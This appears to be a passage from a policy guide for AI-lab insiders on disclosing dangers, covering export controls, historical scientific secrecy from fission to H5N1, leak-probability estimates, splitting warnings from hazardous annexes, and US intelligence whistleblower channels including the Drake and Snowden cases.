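American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so export rules can apply to two people in the same office. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter that ended the controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under the letter, the company no longer needed a licence for transfers of the models, "including deemed export". While the controls lasted, an insider could not lawfully have given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Fable without a licence.

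The insider could still have told the institute that Fable had a problem. Export controls cover products and technical information, not a plain statement that a model is dangerous. Detailed instructions for reproducing the problem would have been riskier to send.

Courts have not settled how far these rules can restrict code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A district court ruled that the program's source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

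### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher consider a law that would let officials classify privately produced AI research, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They find that no agency can do this now and that Congress would have to grant the power explicitly.

Such a law would face strong constitutional objections. Forbidding someone to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and later courts have used his words as a test. Nestor adds that those documents came from the government's own files. Suppressing a private person's ideas should be even harder.

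Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research and the algorithms used in training, because people write and discuss them. They doubt that courts would protect model weights, which are instructions to a machine. In September 2025 they thought the government would struggle to meet Stewart's test, because nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction on that scale. The government would now have a better case for a narrow order covering, for example, a working method of breaking the encryption that banks use. A general worry that researchers may lose control of future models would probably still fail the test.

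Mark and Scher also acknowledge a practical objection. Few people can obtain the materials for nuclear weapons, but someone who reads about an AI technique may be able to try it on an ordinary computer, so a law that came after a leak would achieve little.

The government might also seek secrecy through its agreements with labs. The framework for reviewing models that Conner discusses is unpublished, so insiders can't check whether it calls for companies to keep the results secret.

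### The physicists who chose silence

Physicists kept fission research secret before any law required it. In early 1939 Szilard began urging colleagues to withhold results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. It revived after the war began, when Szilard held back a paper in February 1940 and American journals agreed that year to delay others.

The most important of the withheld papers, according to a history that Mark and Scher cite, showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could help keep a chain reaction going. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American paper might have corrected their mistake. Some historians are less sure that secrecy made the difference, because another German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled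 the measurement, and army officials thought pure graphite would cost too much.

Silence can itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a bomb.

Scientists who held back a paper could still publish it once the danger had passed. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper in May 1940 about using ordinary uranium as a source of atomic energy, withheld it, and published it in 1946.

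### Why the order of disclosures matters

Turner could wait because he lost little by doing so. Similarly, an insider who reports a danger confidentially can still go to the press later if nobody acts, but information can't be made secret again once a newspaper has published it. This favours starting with a confidential report, provided the insider remains free to publish afterwards.

A security agency is the recipient most likely to take away an insider's freedom to share the concern with others. It may learn of a planned publication early enough to go to court to block it, as the Energy Department did with *The Progressive*. It may hire the lab, which would let an official classify the next round of tests. It may also tell the insider something secret, which would limit what the insider can say afterward.

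Insiders can easily overlook that a security agency may tell them classified information in response to their report. Suppose an insider reports that a lab stores its model weights carelessly, and an analyst replies that a foreign intelligence service has already tried to steal them. The insider may still describe the careless storage, subject to their contract, but not the attempted theft. If they later tell a reporter that theft is likely, investigators may suspect them of repeating the briefing, even if they believed it beforehand.

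Before contacting an agency, an insider should therefore write a dated account of what they know and how they know it, and leave it with a lawyer. The account should omit hazardous detail, especially anything about nuclear weapons design, because few lawyers are cleared to hold it. At the meeting, the insider can ask to keep the conversation unclassified and decline to sign a secrecy agreement. But an insider who declines may miss secret information that would show they are wrong or that someone is already fixing the problem.

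The insider should also write the public version of the warning before the meeting. Officials who object can then say which words they consider secret and under what law, and the insider will have a record of having written those words first.

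## Hazardous details and the risk of leaks

The public version of a warning has to be safe for anyone to read, including people who want to cause the harm it describes. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this problem, "information hazard", which means a risk that comes from spreading true information.

The size of the hazard depends on who might misuse the information. A government with its own weapons laboratories will probably discover an easy method anyway, but thousands of less capable people might never find it. Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish, and any single piece matters less while many others are missing. Even a warning that describes no method can give people the idea of causing harm, as when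 American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

### Asilomar

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a workshop in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, about an experiment her group was planning. The group wanted to combine DNA from bacteria with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor, telephoned Paul Berg, who headed the group, and objected that the bacteria involved can live in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind, and they did.

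In February 1975, biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. About 150 scientists attended, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The organisers also invited 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. This let the reporters follow the whole argument and let the scientists change their minds without daily press coverage. On the last day, nearly everyone voted to resume most of the work under safety rules. The first press coverage was largely admiring.

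The goodwill did not last. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to have courts ban the research. *Taking responsibility*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that the scientists' self-regulation secured their autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, judge the result more favourably. Governments relaxed the rules as evidence came in, the United States avoided restrictive national legislation, and after millions of experiments nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Berg and Singer had both helped to organise the conference, but the safety record does not depend on their opinion.

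The scientists at Asilomar could argue in front of reporters because they were mainly afraid of accidents. Anyone using the technique needed to know about the danger, and the technique was already in print. In the later cases, people feared deliberate misuse, so the experimental details were themselves dangerous.

### The mousepox paper

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two Australian researchers, were looking for a way to control mouse populations. They added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and someone might try making the same change to the smallpox virus.

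Before submitting the mousepox result, the researchers consulted Australia's Department of Defence. They also spoke to two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study*. The Journal of Virology published the paper in February 2001, but the public had heard about the work in January because Ramshaw had mentioned it to New Scientist during an interview about something else. Jackson thought the magazine sensationalised the work, although its article *Killer virus* quoted him as saying that the researchers "wanted to warn the general population".

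Lewis and colleagues recount the arguments for and against publishing. The Australian government worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some experts also thought the paper helped by showing that a vaccine alone might not stop smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs. Critics replied that instructions for strengthening a virus like smallpox could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution thought Jackson and Ramshaw should have predicted the result and never done the experiment. But if experts could have predicted the result, publishing it gave a skilled attacker less new information.

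Other scientists did build on the paper. In 2003 American researchers working on defences against bioterrorism made a deadlier mousepox virus. Elisa Harris, a former arms control official, complained to the New York Times that the researchers had known about the Australian results and set out to go further.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta that September, so the main finding was public before any security review.

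The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the two papers. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals Science and Nature remove key details and give them only to researchers who needed them. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that both journals agreed, but Science did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for sharing the missing parts with scientists responsible for such work. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused similar experiments for about a year.

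In February a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains, and that censoring them might damage cooperation with countries where the virus circulates. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses were both transmissible and apparently as dangerous as the original strain. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow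 to make much use of the data.

The vote also had a practical cause. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 American directive allowed basic research to be either openly published or classified, with nothing in between. Classifying these papers was impractical because the researchers had worked in ordinary, open laboratories.

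The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence for it.

### Whether publication caused harm

Nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to the mousepox paper or the H5N1 papers. That is reassuring, but the absence of a rare event over a short period proves little. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, 14 years without it are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of almost one in five each year. Nobody sensible thinks the risk from the H5N1 papers is that high, but that judgment is based on what people know about how hard such weapons are to make, and the years without an incident add little to it.

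The benefits are also hard to measure. Six years after publication, Lewis and colleagues found the arguments largely unresolved. They note that information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper, so information that has caused no harm so far may still cause harm later.

Accidents have had more visible effects on policy than misuse of published papers. Epstein explains that the US government stopped funding certain flu and coronavirus experiments in October 2014 after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1.

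### How each recipient can leak

Withholding a method from the public helps only if the people who receive it privately can keep it.

Journalists may print a hazardous detail because they do not realise it is hazardous, or expose their source while checking a story. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a classified report to check whether it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report. The NSA found that six people had printed it and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site. She was in custody before the article came out and was later sentenced to more than five years in prison.

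Civilian regulators can reveal information through a court order, a public-records request or a careless conversation with the company, as George Galatis discovered at Millstone. Hackers can also steal it, as they did in 2016 when they broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took unpublished company results, which traders used to make money.

Security agencies guard information much more carefully, but they have also lost some of their most dangerous secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found references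 to him in Soviet messages. The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed to stop him, though it had kept Leo Szilard's petition from reaching President Truman.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, announced that hackers had stolen records from background checks on 21.5 million people. American officials linked the theft to China. Many of the records came from forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. Although the agency was civilian, it held personal details about people throughout the defence and intelligence services. An insider who applies for a clearance adds their own details to a file of this kind.

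The NSA's stolen hacking tools did more immediate damage. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to press reports, used it for more than five years without telling the company. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tool. On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. An insider who reports a software flaw to the NSA therefore has to consider that the agency might keep the flaw secret and then fail to stop others from getting the details.

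A hazardous method can leak from the lab even if an insider tells no one about it. In early 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. The insider should therefore compare recipients by how much each would add to the existing risk.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

A simple formula gives the chance of at least one leak when *n* people know a secret for *t* years:

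**1 − e^(−pnt)**

If *p* is the average number of leaks per person per year, a group of *n* people would produce *pnt* leaks on average over *t* years. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of no leaks is e^(−pnt), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−pnt).

The best-known estimate of *p* comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which tests whether huge conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. Grimes, a physicist, used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

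- PRISM, an NSA surveillance programme, which he counted as known to 30,000 people for 6 years
- the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people for 25 years)
- unreliable forensic work at the FBI (500 people for 6 years)

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. PRISM gave the lowest figure, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people who know. The FBI case gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, 60 times higher. Grimes used the PRISM figure so as not to underestimate how well conspirators keep secrets.

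| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak, lower estimate | Chance of a leak, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 71% | Almost 100% |

By the lower estimate, a secret known to 100 people would very probably last a decade, while one known to everyone at a large agency probably would not. The risk of a leak depends equally on how many people know the secret and how long it must be kept, so fixing a flaw in half the time lowers the risk as much as telling half as many people.

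Grimes's own version of the formula differs slightly because it limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know. It therefore never gives more than a 63% chance of a leak in the first year. The two versions give nearly the same result for 100 people. For 30,000 people over ten years, his gives 68%.

### Problems with the estimate

All three secrets came out, because Grimes could not include any that never did. Leaving those out makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. He acknowledges this but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. For example, he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though far fewer people would have known about PRISM. If only 3,000 did, *p* would be about ten times higher. These two errors bias *p* in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

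The Tuskegee case is an especially poor fit, because its doctors had been publishing results in medical journals since the 1930s. The study continued because people who could have read about it did not object, or because officials ignored the people who objected.

Grimes also counted only secrets that became public. Unlike a whistleblower, a spy tells one government and tries to hide the leak from everyone else. Anyone applying his method to the Manhattan Project in July 1945 would have recorded no leak, although Fuchs had been informing Moscow for years. The formula does not suit hacking either. Whoever stole data from the Office of Personnel Management did not need any of its employees to talk, so its computer security mattered more than the size of its staff.

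The insiders in the three cases also had a reason to speak, because they thought the conduct involved was wrong. People may be much less likely to leak a secret they think is worth keeping, such as a method for making a virus deadlier.

Grimes also had to correct the paper within weeks. His original equations multiplied the current rate of leaks by the total time, which works only if the number of people who know the secret stays constant. If that number fell because conspirators died and weren't replaced, the equations could show a fall in the chance that the secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk over time instead. The correction didn't affect the results for groups of constant size, including those in the table above. For a secret about a single event, the number of people needed for a 5% risk of a leak within ten years rose from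 about 650 to about 1,328.

The corrected model still assumes that each year is like the last, a process that Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls "memoryless". This assumption doesn't fit an AI lab, where one resignation can encourage others to speak. The formula is useful for comparing a small group with a large one, but its percentages are not very reliable.

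### Dividing a report

The NSABB first planned to publish the warning in the H5N1 papers and restrict the method. The plan failed largely because nobody had agreed to look after the restricted part. An insider who wants to divide a report this way should find someone able and willing to hold the hazardous part before sending anything.

The public part contains the warning and should include a request for a specific response. The restricted part, or annex, contains the hazardous details and raw evidence, and should go only to people who need it to check the warning or fix the problem.

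Instead of handing over the method, an insider can sometimes give a regulator the title, date and owner of an internal file, which the regulator can then demand from the company. This avoids making another copy and reduces the insider's legal risk. However, it works only if the recipient has the power to demand documents, and it gives the company a chance to alter the file.

Authors often misjudge which details are hazardous. Holtcamp quotes the ethicist Michael Selgelid as saying that scientists generally lack training in security, and notes that neither the mousepox researchers nor their editors had access to classified information about smallpox. An insider should ask a trusted specialist to read the public part before releasing it. It is better to raise a concern about a dangerous experiment before it takes place, when there is no method to keep secret. American biology policy has moved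 in this direction since 2012, with risky projects reviewed when researchers apply for government money.

The main drawback of dividing a report is that fewer people can check it. In 2013 scientists announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep the toxin from being used as a weapon, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Without the sequence, other laboratories found it harder to develop one. The secrecy also delayed the discovery of a mistake. When some of these laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, Lewis and colleagues report, their results contradicted the earlier findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

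An insider can recover some credibility by giving the annex to two or more independent experts who agree to say publicly whether it supports the warning. By the formula, ten reviewers holding an annex for two years would add about a 0.5% chance of a leak, even at the higher estimate. That risk seems worth taking to have someone confirm a serious danger, provided the reviewers can keep hackers out.

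Another method is to publish a cryptographic hash of the annex. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If the company later claims that the insider invented the evidence after publishing the hash, the insider can show the file to a court, which can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. The annex should include some random text, or someone might work out the contents of a short document by testing guesses against the hash. The hash proves that the file existed by the date the hash was published, but not that its contents are true.

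Some warnings cannot be cleanly separated into safe and hazardous parts, because the result itself is a clue. After the United States dropped an atomic bomb, every government knew that one could work. News of the AI labs' progress on encryption could likewise encourage rivals, even if the mathematics stayed secret.

### Applying this to AI

| Concern | Public warning | Restricted annex | How long the annex stays hazardous |
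|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps people make weapons | The model, the type of weapon, who ran the tests and how the company responded | The prompts and the model's answers | The prompts until the company blocks them, the answers perhaps for ever |
| A security flaw | Usually nothing until there is a fix | The location of the flaw and how to exploit it | Until users install the fix |
| Poorly protected model weights | The company's failure to keep a security promise, without naming systems | The systems involved and who can reach them | Until the company secures them |

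If the concern is that a model can help with weapons, the insider should treat the prompts that reveal this differently from the model's answers. A government tester may need the prompts to reproduce the problem, and they are much less useful to an attacker once the company has blocked them. The answers could still help someone who never uses the model. Few people need to read them, and an expert can often judge the danger by watching a supervised test instead of keeping a transcript. If the model is open, the company cannot block the prompts on copies people already have, so the prompts need the same protection as the answers.

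An insider who finds a security flaw should usually tell the company first and the public later, the reverse of the order for other warnings. Many companies have coordinated disclosure schemes, which give them time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. A flaw can still be dangerous after the fix is released. The WannaCry ransomware was able to spread two months after Microsoft had issued a fix because many organisations had not installed it. An insider who later writes publicly about a flaw should therefore leave out working instructions until most users are safe.

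A warning about model weights doesn't need to include them, because the recipient can inspect the company's access records or visit the site. Including them would also be risky, since an attacker who stole a copy could remove the model's safeguards. A company has little control over weights once it shares them. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Even if Meta had approved 10,000 people by then, the chance of a leak in that week would have been below 0.1% by Grimes's lower estimate. Many of the researchers probably saw no harm in sharing the model, and any one of them could have leaked it.

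## Who checks the recipient: lessons from surveillance

A security agency can protect an insider's report from spies and reporters and still suppress it. An agency is most tempted to do this when the report is about the agency itself. American intelligence law relies mainly on inspectors general and two congressional committees to prevent such suppression.

### The urgent concern procedure

An inspector general is supposed to be independent of the agency they investigate, which is hard if the agency's head can dismiss them. The NSA's director used to hire and fire its inspector general, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported. Robert Storch, who took the job in 2018, was the first NSA inspector general nominated by a president and confirmed by the Senate.

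The main whistleblower law for federal employees excludes intelligence staff. Congress gave them a separate procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, for reporting an "urgent concern". The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, lies to Congress about them, and reprisals against people who report them. It excludes disagreements about policy. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the steps:

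1. The employee takes the complaint to their agency's inspector general, or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 intelligence organisations.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency. The community-wide inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence.
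3. The recipient has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow their directions on protecting classified information.

Agency heads help handle complaints that may be about themselves. A head with a conflict of interest can return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence or, for the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, to the secretary of defence. No court can review how officials handle the complaint.

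Despite its name, the 1998 act did not protect anyone from punishment. In 2012, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbade agencies to dismiss or demote intelligence employees, or take away their clearances, for reporting through official channels. Congress put similar rules into law two years later. Employees who suffer reprisals can appeal to their inspector general and then to a panel of three inspectors general, but the agency head can reject the recommendations of either. None of these rules protects an employee who gives classified information to a reporter.

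### When AI lab employees can use these rules

An engineer whose company works for an intelligence agency counts as a contractor's employee. The 1998 procedure covers these employees, but no law specifically protected them from dismissal until January 2018. An engineer without that connection can still write to the community-wide inspector general, who may receive complaints "from any person", but the ban on reprisals covers only intelligence staff.

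The law for the Pentagon's other contractors is stronger. It protects employees who report a breach of law related to a defence contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, an official who manages the contract or certain managers at their own company. If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, and can sue if the department refuses to help or takes too long.

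The contractor law does not require the danger to come from the defence contract, so it might protect a product engineer in California whom SB 53 leaves out, if the lab also sells to the Pentagon. This argument is untested, and a lab could reasonably point out that the Pentagon's first large deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 2025, were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most procurement law. The contractor law also excludes anything an employee learns while working for an intelligence agency.

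Congress bars agencies from enforcing nondisclosure agreements that omit a statement preserving the right to report wrongdoing. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the NSA had no list of the agreements it had written. Investigators tracked down five, none of which contained the full statement. Four did not mention whistleblowers, although the two standard government forms that new employees also sign did. The agency agreed to correct its agreements.

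The evaluation excluded agreements written only for people who are not NSA employees, the kind a lab engineer would be most likely to sign. An engineer offered one would need to check whether it includes the statement of whistleblower rights that was missing from other NSA agreements. The agreements may soon change, because the administration is considering a standard one for the whole government (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*).

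### Drake and Binney

In the late 1990s William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, helped build ThinThread, a cheap system for sorting digital communications. It encrypted Americans' data so that analysts could not identify anyone without a warrant. The NSA instead chose a far more expensive system called Trailblazer, which outside companies would build. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency began collecting Americans' communications without warrants. Binney believed the NSA was using parts of ThinThread with the privacy protections removed, and he retired that October.

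In September 2002 Binney and two other former NSA officials, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting money. Diane Roark, who had monitored the NSA for the House intelligence committee, also signed the complaint. Thomas Drake, an executive still at the agency, gave the investigators evidence. Drake and Roark had also objected to the surveillance. Drake says an NSA lawyer told him that the White House had approved it, and Roark says her objections had no effect on her committee.

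The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004, largely supported the complaint about waste. It found that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost much more. The audit was secret, and the public first saw a heavily redacted version in 2011. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending, by most estimates, more than $1 billion.

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance. The FBI looked for the newspaper's source and in 2007 searched the homes of all five people, none of whom was the source. Prosecutors charged only Drake. He had talked to a Baltimore Sun reporter about Trailblazer, though he says he revealed nothing classified. The indictment, in April 2010, accused him of keeping five classified documents at home, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI. He faced up to 35 years in prison.

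The case against Drake collapsed in June 2011, days before trial. Prosecutors said the judge's rulings would have forced them to reveal sensitive information in court. A former head of the office that oversees classification had also concluded that one of the documents should never have been classified. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation and community service. The judge called it "unconscionable" that the government had waited two and a half years after the search to charge him. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

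The inspector general's office may have made things worse for Drake. It destroyed records that might have helped his defence. The Justice Department at first said this was standard policy, but Drake's lawyers and a federal whistleblower agency later challenged that explanation, according to The Intercept's *Government Watchdog Conducting New Investigation Into Pentagon Whistleblower Retaliation* (2016). John Crane, a former assistant inspector general, has alleged that colleagues gave Drake's name to the Justice Department, even though Drake was a witness for the complaint their office had received.

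### Snowden

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents he had given them. The first was an order from a secret court requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk for years, to search them for contacts of suspected terrorists.

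An official complaint probably could not have stopped the programme. The secret court had repeatedly approved it and the intelligence committees knew about it, so a complaint would have told them little new. Some committee members objected but could not say so openly. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting it.

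Publication gave the courts a case they could decide. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another NSA programme because the people suing could not prove that it affected them. Once the Verizon order was public, the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records. A lower court upheld bulk collection later in 2013, but a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that it went beyond what Congress had authorised, and another appeals court found it illegal in 2020.

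The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, also examined the call-records programme. In January 2014 three of its five members concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The board could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the call records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Six months later it reported much more favourably on the programme that included PRISM, which collected foreigners' communications from internet companies. It found the core of that programme lawful and valuable, but recommended changes.

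Congress ended bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a specific search term. The act also let independent lawyers argue before the secret court in important cases.

Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013, and the US government has charged him under the Espionage Act. It also won the right to more than $5 million of his earnings from a memoir and speeches, using much the same argument as in Frank Snepp's case.

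### The House committee's case against Snowden

In 2016 the House intelligence committee unanimously adopted a report calling Snowden a disgruntled employee, not a whistleblower. The committee said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them on military and intelligence programmes with no bearing on Americans' privacy. It also found no evidence that he had raised his concerns with any oversight official.

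The criticism about the documents is the most serious. Snowden gave a Hong Kong newspaper details of computers in China that the NSA had hacked, which had nothing to do with the rights of Americans. He could have exposed the call records programme with the four-page Verizon order alone. He instead handed over such a large archive that journalists had to decide which parts were hazardous, and they sometimes failed to protect those parts. In 2014 the New York Times published a document online with redacted names that readers could recover.

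The committee's figure, however, counts what investigators believe he took, and nobody has established how much of that he passed on. Reporters also found errors in the report's account of his life. The committee was not a neutral judge either, since it had overseen the NSA while the agency collected the call records.

Snowden has insisted that he tried internal channels first (CNN, 2018). The NSA has released only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers a general question about which kinds of legal authority take precedence. His other defence, that contractors lacked protection, is stronger. He could have filed a complaint under the 1998 act, but Obama's directive would not have stopped his employer from dismissing him for it.

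### Problems with comparing the two cases

These cases suggest that an official complaint is unlikely to stop a secret programme that the president, a court and the relevant committees have all accepted. Two cases cannot prove that official channels generally fail and the press generally works, and these two are not independent, since Snowden has said that Drake's treatment influenced his decision to go to journalists.

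The disclosures also differed in content. Drake supported a formal complaint about wasted money, and the inspector general agreed with it on that subject. Snowden had a court order that any newspaper reader could understand, while the complaint's comparison of two data systems would probably have attracted little attention however it became public. Drake also eventually spoke to a reporter, so his case is not a pure test of internal channels.

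Both men are also well known because their cases went badly for them or for the government. If an NSA analyst reports an illegal practice and the agency quietly ends it, the public may never find out, so nobody can calculate how often reporting succeeds from the famous cases.

The New York Times story of 2005 complicates the rule further. It revealed warrantless surveillance to the public. Congress responded in 2008 by authorising much of it, under more supervision from the secret court, and by protecting the phone companies from lawsuits. Publicity forced Congress to make a decision, but many critics of the programme wanted a different one.

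### The Church Committee

Congress once investigated the intelligence agencies much more aggressively than it did in Drake's time. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. The following month the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to investigate the agencies. The committee had its own staff and could subpoena witnesses, and it interviewed about 800 people over 15 months.

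The Church Committee found that telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of international telegrams for 30 years. It also documented CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and an anonymous FBI letter that apparently urged Martin Luther King Jr. to kill himself. President Ford asked the committee to keep its report on the assassination plots secret, but it published the report anyway. Its work led to the permanent Senate intelligence committee in 1976 and to a 1978 law requiring warrants from a special court for much of the surveillance inside the United States.

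Insiders helped bring about the Church committee's investigation. In 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, revealed in a magazine that the Army was watching civilian protesters. He then worked for a Senate subcommittee that investigated the practice, and later for Church's committee. After his public warning, the Senate could demand records that no magazine could have obtained.

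Conditions were unusually favourable because President Nixon had resigned over Watergate a few months earlier and trust in the executive was very low. A parallel inquiry in the House went less well. In January 1976 the House voted to keep its committee's report secret, and someone leaked it to a newspaper. The permanent committees and the special court that came out of these reforms later accepted the bulk collection of call records. A legislature may investigate secret agencies best when it has not already approved what they are doing.

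### A complaint about the director

A more recent complaint under the urgent concern procedure was about the official at the top of it. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that a highly classified report had been restricted for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The employee accused Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, of restricting the report, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). The law usually handles a conflict of interest by sending the complaint to the director, which does not help when the complaint is about the director.

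This chronology comes from Whistleblower Aid (2026), a nonprofit whose lawyers represent the employee. In early June 2025 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. The employee learned of this on 6 June and asked that day for Gabbard's directions on contacting the committees. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. The employee did not learn of that decision for almost eight months, although the law requires inspectors general to report any action on a complaint within three days.

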